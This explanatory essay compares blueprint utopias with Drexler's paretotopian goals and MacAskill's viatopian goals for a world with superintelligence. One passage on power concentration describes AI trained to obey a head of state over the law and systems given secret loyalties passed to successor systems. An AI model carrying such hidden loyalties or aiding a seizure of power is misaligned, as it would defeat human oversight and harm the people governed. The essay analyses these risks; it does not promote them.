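# Paretotopian and viatopian goals as alternatives to blueprint utopias

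## What is a blueprint utopia, and why look for another kind of goal?

A blueprint utopia is a detailed picture of the ideal society, fixed in advance and used as the target of policy. People have drawn such pictures for well over two thousand years. In the twentieth century, several philosophers argued that this is dangerous, because someone who is sure of the picture may feel entitled to force it on everyone else. Artificial intelligence has revived the dispute. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains, and the people who steer the transition to it will need some idea of where they want it to lead. Paretotopia and viatopia are two recent attempts to give them a goal without a blueprint.

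The classic blueprint is Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BCE. Its main speaker, Socrates, designs a city in which philosophers rule over fixed classes of soldiers and workers, because only philosophers know the true and unchanging standard of goodness that a city should copy. Socrates calls the plan difficult but possible. As a first step, the new rulers would send everyone over the age of ten out into the country and, without giving the parents a say, keep the children and raise them away from their parents' habits.

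How literally Plato meant this is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains that Socrates sketches the city because he thinks defining justice in a city will help to define justice in a person. The city may therefore be more a way to make an argument than a plan to carry out. Still, it has the features that worried later critics: only a few people understand the final state, and they must remake the population to fit it.

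### Popper's two engineers

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, built the best-known case against blueprints while fascism was overrunning Europe. His 1940 lecture *Ideal and Reality in Society* contrasted the utopian engineer with the piecemeal engineer. The utopian engineer reasons that an action is rational only if it serves an end, so before taking any political step we must decide on our ultimate end, draw a blueprint of the ideal state, and then look for the means to build it. Popper admitted that this sounds convincing. The piecemeal engineer may have an ideal society in mind but does not work from it. He looks for the worst evils around him and fights those, changing one institution at a time, such as a health insurance scheme or a court of arbitration. If a reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and he can adjust it.

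Part of Popper's argument is that nobody has the experience to predict what rebuilding a whole society will do. Mechanical engineers can plan entire factories on paper because they have already made all kinds of mistakes on earlier machines, he argued, but social planners have no comparable experience. Rebuilding a society also inconveniences many people for a long time, so the planners learn to ignore complaints, including reasonable ones that would reveal their errors.

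Popper's deeper argument is about ends. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, he observed that a scientist can learn from physics how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not whether he ought to. Likewise, no experiment can decide between two pictures of the ideal society. Argument can help, but it will not always bring the two sides to agree, and their remaining disagreement is something like a religious one. Two blueprints for the same society cannot both go ahead, so the utopian must win his rivals over or crush them. He must also keep them crushed, because construction takes many years and people's ideals shift during an upheaval. If the aim changes halfway, the sacrifices already made may have led away from the new aim. Popper thought the aim could be held constant for so long only by suppressing criticism through propaganda and force.

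People who cannot settle a disagreement about ends by reason need not resort to force. They can vote, bargain or move away, and Popper himself recommended compromise where interests clash. His argument is strongest against someone who needs the whole blueprint, for whom half of it might be worth nothing. His positive advice drew on the idea that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals, because those who suffer can tell the rest of us what is wrong. That seems right about the suffering but less right about the remedy, since people who all deplore unemployment can fight for decades over what to do about it.

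Piecemeal and utopian engineering can also be hard to tell apart while they are happening. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political books. He thought the Russian revolution was progressive, and the outside world did not yet know the worst. The collectivisation of Soviet agriculture, which led to some 10 million deaths, now looks like a clear example of utopian engineering. An ambitious project is not necessarily utopian in Popper's sense. He was willing to work for an international police force that would prevent wars, but he objected to rebuilding all of society toward an end that nobody may question.

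### Berlin and the price of perfection

Popper held that we cannot prove which ideal society is the right one, but Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, denied that a right one exists. He thought that the things people care about most conflict with each other. Complete liberty would leave the strong free to prey on the weak, and full justice leaves too little room for mercy. In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (excerpted at length in The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom*), Berlin used the phrase "final solution" for the belief that all these values must somehow fit together in the end. He argued that logic does not guarantee that they do, and that experience suggests they don't.

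He then asked what would follow if people were sure they could reach such a perfect state. "Any method of bringing this final state nearer would then seem fully justified," he wrote, however much freedom was lost. If perfection would end all serious conflict for every later generation, the suffering of one generation looks small by comparison.

In *A Message to the 21st Century*, a short credo for a 1994 ceremony at the University of Toronto, Berlin described how such a belief escalates. The believers think the truth is simple, so they assume that anyone who resists it is stupid or malevolent, and they never take resistance as a sign that the blueprint might be wrong. They try persuasion first, and as each method fails they move on to laws, then coercion, and finally terror.

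In the same text Berlin blamed the mass killings of the twentieth century on this idea more than on fear, greed or the love of power. That is a large historical claim, and he conceded that he was no historian. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that certainty removes a scruple that would otherwise restrain people who are not especially cruel. Someone could also accept Berlin's view that liberty and equality conflict, yet pick one and impose it. His remedy was to bargain and make trade-offs, giving up so much liberty for so much equality, and he knew that this would inspire few young idealists.

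### From confidence to seizure

Popper and Berlin together explain how a well-meaning person might attempt a power grab. A power grab is an attempt by a person, group or state to gain control over others who have not agreed to it and cannot undo it. For example, a mayor would be attempting a power grab by abolishing elections with the backing of the police, but not by winning a second term.

Suppose a leader believes that she knows the best society, that it is far better than any alternative, and that other people, left to themselves, would build something different. She can share power, in which case compromise will dilute her plan or voters will drop it, or she can take control and carry it out. The surer she is of the plan, the more she thinks sharing power would lose, and the more risk and harm she will accept to take control. But if she thinks a rival's vision may well be the right one,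 sole control appeals to her much less, because she might use it to build the wrong society permanently.

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that many past utopias look like nightmares to later readers. Each generation was confident about the perfect society, and its descendants found the mistakes obvious. He expects the same to happen to any utopia we might design today. This is a reason to distrust complete designs, but it does not show that every part of every design is mistaken, and it will not persuade a leader who is confident enough to think her own design is the exception.

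Not everyone who wants control has a blueprint. When Salon interviewed the futures consultant Monika Bielskyte in 2023, the interviewer worried that AI companies' promises, such as curing all diseases and settling space, could excuse almost any harm done along the way. Bielskyte suspected that for some technology billionaires these visions are mainly a cover for making money. Both were giving strong opinions about other people's motives, but the difference between them matters because getting rid of blueprints would remove the true believer's reason to seize power and not the opportunist's. A replacement goal therefore has to address opportunists too.

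### What AI changes

Until now, anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed many helpers, and helpers can refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. The leaders of such undertakings have to convince their workers that the work is at least acceptable. If AI systems can do the work instead, that check weakens, and a small group could in principle take over a government without human help. For example, developers might train military AI to obey a head of state instead of the law, or give a system a hidden loyalty to the people who built it.

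None of this is bound to happen. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups, that competition could keep powerful AI in many hands, and that controlling one government falls far short of controlling everything. The outcome depends largely on whether a single developer or state gains a large lead and keeps it.

The other change is that a mistaken blueprint could last much longer. Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become so entrenched that later generations cannot change them. On a small scale, a founder might endow a school on condition that it teach only in Latin, under terms that no court or governor can ever vary. Whole societies have so far been harder to bind. Popper considered it a weakness of utopian projects that they outlive their founders, whose successors may want something else, but this weakness often helped the people living under those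 projects. 80,000 Hours expects concentrated power to reinforce itself, since those who hold it can use their advantage in AI to secure their position. It also considers AI systems that pass a secret loyalty on to later systems. A founder with such tools would have much less to fear from successors, and the blueprint could last as long as the systems that enforce it.

### Solving problems one at a time

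One response is to give up on destinations. Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer, coined the word "protopia" in *Protopia*, a 2011 post on his blog The Technium, for a condition in which today is better than yesterday, though perhaps only by a little. Protopia brings as many new problems as new benefits, which Kelly thinks is why it is so hard to picture. He was mostly offering a forecast and a hope, whereas MacAskill uses "protopianism" for the rule that we should solve the most urgent problems one by one, with no large picture of where society should end up. MacAskill traces this rule to Popper's piecemeal engineering.

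MacAskill sees a lot in favour of this rule but doubts that it would work for superintelligence, which will bring many huge problems at once. Governments could speed AI up to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, or slow it down to gain time to improve security and the ability to coordinate. Either choice makes progress on one urgent problem at the expense of another. The Forethought essay compares protopianism to climbing by always taking a small step upward, which may lead only to the top of the nearest hill rather than the highest.

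Popper's rule for ranking problems was to relieve misery before promoting happiness, with our most immediate duties owed to the present generation and the next. Applied to AI, that rule seems to favour developing it quickly, since sick people are suffering now and AI might help them. A piecemeal reformer could reply that a possible catastrophe is also an urgent evil, much as Popper treated the danger of war. But the reformer would then have to weigh diseases that are killing people today against a disaster that may never happen, and Popper's rule gives no method for comparing them.

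Lock-in is a further and probably worse difficulty. The piecemeal method is safe because the reformer can change one institution, see what happens and correct any errors. It stops being safe when errors can't be corrected, and a society that hands its army to automated systems may be unable to reverse that decision.

### Goals without a blueprint

An alternative goal should therefore be definite enough to rank problems but open enough that nobody can use it to justify ruling others. Two ideas from economics help describe the candidates. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. If one neighbour has too many eggs and the other too many apples, and they swap some, both gain and nobody loses. The gains need not be equal. A change that makes one neighbour rich and leaves the other no better or worse off is also a Pareto improvement. Diminishing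 marginal utility means that each further unit of a resource is worth less to its holder than the one before. For example, a first blanket helps a great deal on a cold night, but a fifth adds very little.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes aiming for paretotopia, a set of reachable futures in which almost everyone is far better off than today and almost no one is worse off. Resources would be so plentiful that cooperation would be a better bet than conquest. MacAskill proposes viatopia, an intermediate state from which a society can steer itself to a near-best future, even though nobody can yet describe that future. The question is whether either goal weakens the incentive to seize power or only postpones conflict between people who want different things.

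## What is a paretotopian goal?

A paretotopian goal is to reach a future that almost everyone alive today would strongly prefer to the present. The name combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement," the economists' term for a change that benefits someone and leaves no one worse off. Drexler allows a few losers, because any change affecting billions of people will have some. He also wants the gains to be very large, whereas a Pareto improvement can be small.

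Drexler presented the idea in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London to supporters of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. He developed it further in a 2024 essay of the same name, and later made it part of a broader scheme in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which brings together 27 of his articles on AI.

The abundance is supposed to come from automation. In the talk, Drexler described AI as a widening range of services that carry out tasks for people. One of those tasks is research and development, including the development of better AI, so each advance speeds up the next and productive capacity could grow enormously. He regards AI as a resource that people steer, not as something with its own aims, so the rivals in his argument are people, companies and states. If AI systems did come to pursue their own goals, they would be another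 party to bargain with, and his argument would not cover them.

### Two parties and a growing pie

Suppose two parties, A and B, each own half of all resources. If the total is 1, each has 0.5. While the total stays fixed, A can gain only what B loses. This is a zero-sum game, and many people picture rivalry over land or oil this way.

Drexler measures what resources are worth to their owner by the logarithm of the amount, which is a simple way to put diminishing marginal utility into numbers. Every doubling adds the same utility, about 0.69 with natural logarithms, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

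Now let the total grow, first by 50% and then a thousandfold. Drexler drew the results as curves. In numbers, with each party's utility measured from its starting point, they look like this:

| Total resources | Split between A and B | A holds | B holds | Change in A's utility | Change in B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90% / 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
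| 1.5 | 50% / 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| 1.5 | 90% / 10% | 1.35 | 0.15 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 50% / 50% | 500 | 500 | +6.91 | +6.91 |
| 1,000 | 90% / 10% | 900 | 100 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

If A and B each start with 0.5, growth of 50% lets both gain, provided they divide the total fairly evenly. But if A takes 90%, B is left with 0.15 and has strong reason to resist. After thousandfold growth, the same split leaves B with 100, which is 200 times its original holding.

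The smallest share that B could accept without ending up poorer than today also falls, to a third of the total after 50% growth and to one part in 2,000 after thousandfold growth. In the talk, Drexler pointed to the same reversal from A's side. With 50% growth, taking 90% of everything is greedier than taking all the gains, because A has to take some of what B already owned. With thousandfold growth it is less greedy, because B still gets a share of the gains.

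A still has a reason to want more than half. In this model, taking 90% instead of 50% adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, to A's utility, whether the total is 1, 1.5 or 1,000. Growth raises the gain that each party gets from an equal split, which is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, after 50% growth and ln 1,000, or about 6.9, after thousandfold growth. The extra utility from taking 90% is therefore larger than the gain from an equal split after 50% growth, but less than a tenth of it after thousandfold growth.

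If A were certain to succeed, then, it would still do better by taking the 90%. The argument therefore also depends on the chance of failure. Drexler argued next that trying to take nearly everything creates a conflict that would not otherwise exist, and that A could lose its share of the expansion as a result. A would be risking something worth 6.9 to gain an extra 0.59. He concluded that A does best to aim for an outcome that looks at least reasonably fair to everyone else. He did not estimate the risk, although the conclusion depends on how large it is.

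The parties need not start out equal. If A begins with 0.9 and B with 0.1, and both holdings grow a thousandfold, each gains the same 6.9 on a natural-log scale. The rich can stay ahead of the poor while everyone becomes vastly better off. Drexler's example, which he told the audience was serious, has billionaires building starships while the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft".

### One decision, seen from today

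In a footnote to the essay, Drexler adds a premise he calls important to the argument: the parties must face, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion and judge it from their present position.

Drexler's example is a person with $100,000 a year to spend. In one case, she can either keep that income or double it to $200,000. In the other, she will receive either $100 million or $200 million. The two doublings are equally valuable on a logarithmic scale, but Drexler thinks most people would care far more about the first. Either of the larger sums would change the life of someone living on $100,000, and the difference between them would matter little to her. He infers that how much people value an outcome depends on their situation when they consider it.

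If Drexler is right, abundance does make the gains from greed feel smaller, at least beforehand. This is his judgement about most people, not a measured result, though it is easy to believe. Utility that levels off faster than a logarithm would also explain the example, without reference to the person's point of view. The two explanations have different implications for what happens after the expansion. On Drexler's, someone who has grown used to $100 million may care a great deal about doubling it, so the temptation that looked small before the expansion could return.

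He also needs the premise because ordinary growth gives a very different result. He notes that the world economy has typically grown by around 3.5% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold expansion takes about two centuries. Each year's growth, shared equally, adds only 0.03 to each party's utility, while raising one party's share from half to 90% still adds 0.59 to that party's utility, about 17 times as much. Two parties that bargained over each year's growth separately would have a strong motive to fight every time. AI changes this result only if it brings the expansion within the period that today's leaders plan for.

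Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts very fast change, with AI perhaps driving a century of technological progress in a few years, but it expects a rapid succession of hard-to-reverse choices rather than one decision. These include how to handle new weapons of mass destruction and who may claim resources in space. A government that considered each choice separately could find a reason to grab something every time.

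A leader who foresaw the whole expansion could still treat these choices as parts of one plan, and would be less willing to risk the others for any one of them. Drexler's premise may therefore depend more on foresight than on a single moment of decision. At the start of the essay, he says the prospect of abundance can reshape incentives only if people understand it in advance.

### How much growth does the argument need?

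The thousandfold figure is illustrative, and much less growth would be enough. Once the total has grown fivefold, a 10% share is worth 0.5, which is what B began with. Any growth beyond that leaves even the poorer party in a 90/10 split better off than today. After tenfold growth, the shared gain from an equal split is ln 10, about 2.3, or roughly four times the extra that A gets from taking 90%. The incentive to cooperate is weaker than at a thousandfold but much stronger than at 50% growth.

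Even tenfold growth within a few years would be unprecedented in economic history, and the evidence for it is thin. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers one common argument, that physical things can multiply very fast because fruit fly populations can double in days, and judges it weak evidence about AI when taken alone. It finds exploratory engineering more promising, which means working out detailed and physically plausible routes to a future technology. Much of Drexler's reputation rests on work of this kind.

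Drexler has a poor record of predicting dates. In the EA Forum discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one commenter recalled that seven futurists made forecasts in 1995 for the next thirty years, and that a later evaluation ranked Drexler last. He had expected molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026, and none of this has happened. Others replied that he has since largely stopped predicting dates, and that he would look more right than wrong if these things came within another thirty years.

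That defence works better for his engineering than for his politics. A leader will not forgo a grab today for abundance that might be sixty years away. She has to believe the abundance will come soon enough to benefit her or her country.

### What abundance helps with, and what it leaves alone

Some features of real life make cooperation more attractive than it is in the bare model. People can have enough of some things, such as food, and the utility of these flattens faster than a logarithm. Many valuable goods are also non-rivalrous: one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A vaccine formula, for example, works just as well after a neighbouring country has copied it. Drexler expects information goods of this kind to become more important, leaving less to fight over.

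Uncertainty is another reason not to try to seize dominance. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that no state can justifiably be confident of winning such a race. It cannot foresee which technical approach will succeed or how new weapons will perform in battle, and it does not know what its rivals have already stolen. For years the United States failed to notice that the Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon had penetrated its critical infrastructure. Drexler accepts that it might eventually become clear which side would dominate, but he thinks this could be the most dangerous moment, because the side that expected to lose might strike first.

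Drexler concedes that wealth does not affect all motives for conflict in this way. People also compete for positional goods, such as rank, whose value depends on having more than others. Only one person can be the richest in the world, however rich everybody becomes. He replies that a vast increase in wealth softens the problem somewhat, since large inequalities could persist while everyone lives well. That might satisfy people who want to keep their place, but it does little for those who want a higher one, because they can rise only if somebody else falls.

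He calls the desire for power over others a remaining problem, and it may be the most serious one where power grabs are concerned. For someone who wants to rule, a thousandfold increase in wealth is no substitute. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he scores cooperation between great powers at 95 and outright victory at 100, then admits in a footnote that this small gap may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land.

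Resources can also pay for weapons, so a party may fear its rival's wealth even if it has plenty of its own. Drexler believes that each side could protect itself without threatening the others, but he writes in a later synthesis that abundance alone won't achieve this, because it "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". He thinks that competition for land underlies much of the history of war, but he expects its effects to last even if that competition vanished, since religion, ethnicity and grievance now sustain conflicts of their own.

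Drexler's last concession qualifies his definition of paretotopian outcomes. The 2024 essay describes them as better than the current state for almost everyone, but in a footnote he sets aside the deep disruption of human affairs that he regards as inevitable wherever technology becomes so powerful. He calls it a moot point in practice whether any realistic future, taken as a whole, would be preferable to the present. This is reasonable if the present is not going to last anyway, but a person who loses a trade or a way of life might well say that the change has made her worse off, even if she owns more.

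### Agreements prepared in advance

Even if the argument is sound, it cannot influence leaders who do not believe in the abundance. In 2018, Drexler complained that there was no overlap between the technologies policymakers find credible and those that physics and engineering make realistic. He suggested that analysts begin with milder prospects that officials could discuss without embarrassment, rather than try to change governments' minds straight away. Ministers who would dismiss harvesting energy on the scale of the solar system might still discuss extremely cheap solar power. They could plan for widespread automation without accepting that superintelligence is coming. Many of the same policy problems arise in the milder cases, so the plans would still be useful if the changes turned out to be larger.

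The planning would take place through track two diplomacy, informal talks between experts outside official negotiations. Participants would look for arrangements that very different groups could accept. Drexler named the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor, and he thought participants would need to understand each group's concerns in its own language. They would produce draft agreements and contingency plans, but no government would have to endorse them or change its current policy.

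He expected that AI would eventually transform the economy so visibly that the assumptions behind official policy would collapse and leaders would look for alternatives. Competing for resources in the South China Sea, for example, would seem absurd to people who expected great abundance. If the groundwork had been done well, each government would already have a workable agreement to turn to, and would know that its rivals had seen it too.

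Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) sketches how this might unfold. Analysts study how AI could improve defences and help states verify each other's promises, while informal talks reveal common ground between rivals. As uncertainty about an arms race grows, governments adopt the resulting contingency plans as policy. They then use AI to build verified defensive systems quickly, until their remaining disputes no longer threaten anyone's survival. In Drexler's account, governments can keep pursuing win-lose strategies in the meantime and change course late, provided they do so before a crisis.

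A recent example of such groundwork is Plan A, a proposal connected with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan, describes its central element as a joint system with China for regulating AI. In the plan's scenario, the American government realises in the late 2020s that it has no control over events while the AI race continues. The plan is close to what Drexler recommended, because people outside government have written an agreement that officials did not ask for but may one day want.

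*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay on the blog Strange Cities by a long-time reader of his work, calls this approach "strategic judo". Drexler tries to arrange the situation so that powerful people will push towards a good outcome for their own reasons, without his having to persuade them. The approach fits his assumption that governments are self-interested, and it could work on opportunists as well as idealists. But the essay lists as an open question which concrete actions would be steps towards or away from a paretotopian world.

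Timing is also a problem, because the push must be strong enough to discredit official policy yet come before the crisis that the new policy is meant to prevent. Military planners prepare contingency plans too, including some for winning, so a frightened leader will find those alongside the plans for the new policy. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an EA Forum survey of hopeful scenarios for the period after human-level AI, identifies a related gap in arguments from abundance, which do not explain what would prevent a last scramble for position just before the abundance arrives. The prospect of enormous growth could make the scramble worse if shares of the expansion will depend on who holds what when it begins.

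### Many acceptable outcomes

A paretotopian goal is a region of possible societies rather than the single society a blueprint specifies. In the two-party model with thousandfold growth, neither side ends up poorer than today if A's share is between 0.05% and 99.95%. Drexler's region is narrower, because every party must gain a great deal and the division must look reasonably fair, but it still contains countless arrangements. He said in the talk that paretotopian policies do not impose one pattern on the world. Many different policies can belong to the region if they are compatible with each other and lead to stable, attractive results.

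With enough resources, a religious community and a secular one could each build the society they want in separate places without needing the other's share, which removes part of the conflict that Popper saw between rival blueprints. More resources help less when both groups want the same thing. The EA Forum survey gives the example of two groups that claim one holy site, since more wealth cannot produce a second. The standard answer is a lottery, though it is unclear who would run it or make the loser accept the result.

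Drexler was not alone in looking for goals that people with different values could share. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, who thank Drexler for comments, ask which policy changes many different parties would have reason to favour if superintelligence were coming, without choosing one ethical theory. They stress that the ceiling for growth is surprisingly high, which makes it especially important not to squander the opportunity. Yet when they discuss how coordination between states might fail catastrophically, they mention the option of preferring a path that gives some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. People who believe in abundance can therefore favour concentrating power as well as sharing it. Drexler's preference for sharing also depends on his claims that a larger share adds little and that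 trying to take it is dangerous.

A would-be ruler might even cite the paretotopian standard in his own defence. Suppose A seizes control, keeps 99% of a thousandfold larger total and leaves B with the rest. B now holds 10, twenty times as much as before, so neither has lost resources. The outcome may still fail Drexler's definition, which requires that people strongly prefer the outcome as a whole, because B may care more about self-government than about being twenty times richer. But only B can say whether this is true, and a ruler who has already taken control does not have to ask B.

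## What is a viatopian goal?

A viatopian goal is to reach a state from which society can steer itself to a near-best future, without settling now what that future should be. MacAskill calls such a state "viatopia", meaning "by way of this place".

Drexler judges a future by whether almost everyone would be far better off than they are now, while MacAskill compares it with the best future that people could have reached. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill considers a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of the things we now want. Nearly everyone might prefer it to the present, so Drexler could count it as a success, but MacAskill thinks it might achieve only a small part of what was possible.

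### Higher ground

MacAskill introduced viatopia in his January 2026 Forethought essay with two comparisons. A teenager with little idea what she wants to do with her life can still tell that a good education will keep her options open. Adventurers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he used the adventurers to distinguish his view from utopianism and protopianism. Utopian adventurers would guess at the right path and follow it. Protopian ones would deal with problems as they come up, such as running low on supplies. Viatopian ones would climb the hill, even if it lies away from both the most likely path and the nearest food.

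A utopian who believed in classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total happiness, might build a powerful AI to pursue that goal and hand the world over to it. MacAskill thinks this would be very bad, because we would probably build our own moral mistakes into the future. He would first improve society's ability to choose between moral views, and leave the choice open in the meantime.

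### From surviving to flourishing

The idea of viatopia grew out of the long reflection, which MacAskill and fellow philosopher Toby Ord had promoted for years. The long reflection is a proposed stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible choices. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection* page, humanity would first make itself safe, then reflect, and only then arrange the universe's resources based on its conclusions. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia.

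*Better Futures* explains why MacAskill thinks safety is not enough. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that its future if it succeeds is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill says figures like these are close to his own views, though he admits that improving the future in this way is probably harder than preventing catastrophe.

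The comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure, and many people would choose a much higher one. If ending poverty, disease and dictatorship were enough for a near-best future, ordinary progress might take us there. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that viatopia would then be of little interest, because we would probably reach it anyway. He and Moorhouse compare the best future to an island that a ship must find, and they think the island is small. MacAskill guesses that, at least on utilitarian views, the best things are far better than things that fall only slightly short of them, so a society could get most things right and still miss most of the value.

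### What a viatopia would need

MacAskill borrowed an idea from the American political philosopher John Rawls to describe a viatopia without specifying the future it should lead to. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill suggests there are also societal primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. His examples are material abundance, scientific and technological capability, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to gain from trade and to coordinate well enough to avoid war and other contests that leave the participants worse off overall.

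A rich, safe and peaceful tyranny could have most of these goods without being on course for a good future. MacAskill therefore adds conditions on how a society sets its direction. A viatopia should preserve optionality, meaning that a wide variety of futures remain possible. Its people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and they should organise collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. They should make decisions in ways that help them realise their values as fully as possible. The arrangement should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

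He offers this list as an illustration, not a definition, and some of the items conflict. Developing technology quickly may bring abundance sooner but increase the risk of catastrophe. Stability can reduce optionality, because people may be unable to replace stable institutions that turn out to be bad.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill answers the second conflict with the example of the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. The delegates agreed on procedures that made some things hard to change but left room for debate and experiment. Giving absolute power to one family would also have locked something in, but it would have left later generations far less room to develop. The example is good, but it is also a warning, because the same delegates protected slavery, and it took a civil war before the country abolished it by amendment.

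### The formal definition

In a footnote to the essay, MacAskill defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The expected value is the average value of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, so there is a one in 10,000 chance of doing better. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

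If a best feasible outcome is worth 1 and a worthless one 0, a society qualifies when its expected value is 0.5 or more. Here are some examples:

| What the society can expect | Calculation | Expected value | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome worth 0.5, for certain | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| An even chance of the best feasible outcome or a worthless one | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
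| A 60% chance of the best feasible outcome, otherwise one worse than worthless (−0.25) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| A 55% chance of an outcome worth 0.9, otherwise a worthless one | 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0 | 0.495 | No |
| An 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.1, otherwise a worthless one | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.08 | No |

The last row uses the illustrative figures from *Better Futures*, which put today's world far from viatopia. Even if we removed every risk of catastrophe, the expected value would rise only to 0.1. If the chance of survival stayed at 80%, the surviving futures would have to average 62.5% of the best feasible value to reach viatopia.

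Some of the other results are odd. MacAskill counts an outcome as near-best if it has at least 90% of the best feasible value. The society in the first row qualifies as a viatopia even though it is certain to fall below that threshold. The society in the fourth row will probably reach the threshold but narrowly fails to qualify. The society in the second row has an even chance of losing everything, and few people would describe it as "on track".

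MacAskill has another definition for people who doubt that the value of outcomes can be quantified. It says a viatopia is a society with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. None of the five societies in the table would qualify. This definition is vaguer, but it is closer to what "on track" normally means, and nobody could use it to defend staking the whole future on a coin toss.

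Neither version requires people to share power. Suppose a ruler takes control of the world. There is an even chance that she has the right values and will build the best feasible future; otherwise, the result will be worthless. Her society qualifies under the formula, while a democracy with an expected value of 0.45 does not.

MacAskill leaves room for an objection to this by defining an outcome as the whole history of a society, so that how a future comes about can count towards its value. Someone could hold that a future is never near-best if a dictator seized power to bring it about, however benevolent she was afterwards. If the seizure reduced the value of her success from 1 to 0.8, her society's expected value would fall to 0.4 and it would no longer qualify. But this objection works only if the person calculating the value already cares about the process, and a would-be ruler who cares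 only about results can leave the seizure out.

MacAskill would give the ruler much worse odds. He told 80,000 Hours that any single actor probably has the wrong moral outlook, even after reflection. If he is right, a dictatorship would usually fail the test in practice, but that conclusion depends on his estimate of the odds, which the ruler may not share.

We also cannot use the formula directly to determine whether a real society is a viatopia, because we would need to know how good every possible future is, which is what the people of a viatopia are supposed to find out. In practice, we have to judge by the goods and steering conditions, which works only if they are reliable signs of a high expected value.

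### Who decides, and when

In the comments on the Forethought essay, reader David Mathers noted that it did not mention the concentration of power or wealth. In the later interview, MacAskill's first questions about viatopia were how widely power should be shared and who should have it. Those with power might include only one society, all humans, or AI systems and future generations too. He also asked when people should make the biggest decisions, and whether to make them by voting or through markets such as auctions.

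MacAskill considers these questions more important than his current answers, which he expects to change, but he strongly favours distributing power. Some people who worry about extinction would prefer very few powerful actors, perhaps only one, until the danger has passed. He thinks this could get humanity through the danger but would probably leave it unable to find a near-best future.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the last main essay of the 2025 series, suggests practical steps, including slowing down the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and using AI to improve human decision-making. MacAskill also suggests making explicitly temporary commitments to keep options open. For example, governments could agree on rules for mining asteroids that expire after twenty years unless everyone renews them. This would provide some order in the meantime without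 binding people's descendants.

### Three possible forms

The long reflection is the most demanding form of viatopia because it requires humanity as a whole to take part in an inquiry and wait for the result. In one 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggested perhaps a million years. By 2026, he thought it might not take long in calendar time, since superintelligence could do so much of the thinking.

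Stefan Torges disputed this in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026. He argued that AI can greatly speed up learning about facts, but people still change their values at a human pace. Suppose an AI simulates a man's future reflection and tells him that he would eventually give up his desire for revenge. He would still want revenge, because he hasn't had the experiences that would change him. Torges thinks that reflection could finish within months only if people handed almost all of it over to AI. They would then be giving control of the future to later versions of themselves, whose values might seem alien to them. People do sometimes change their values after one conversation or one bad year, so this need not take thousands of years, though for a whole society it probably takes more than months.

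Another difficulty is that humanity may not be able to make itself safe first and reflect afterwards. The EA Forum page reports the criticism that nearly eliminating extinction risk would require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and the enhancement of human minds. These are the decisions people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected.

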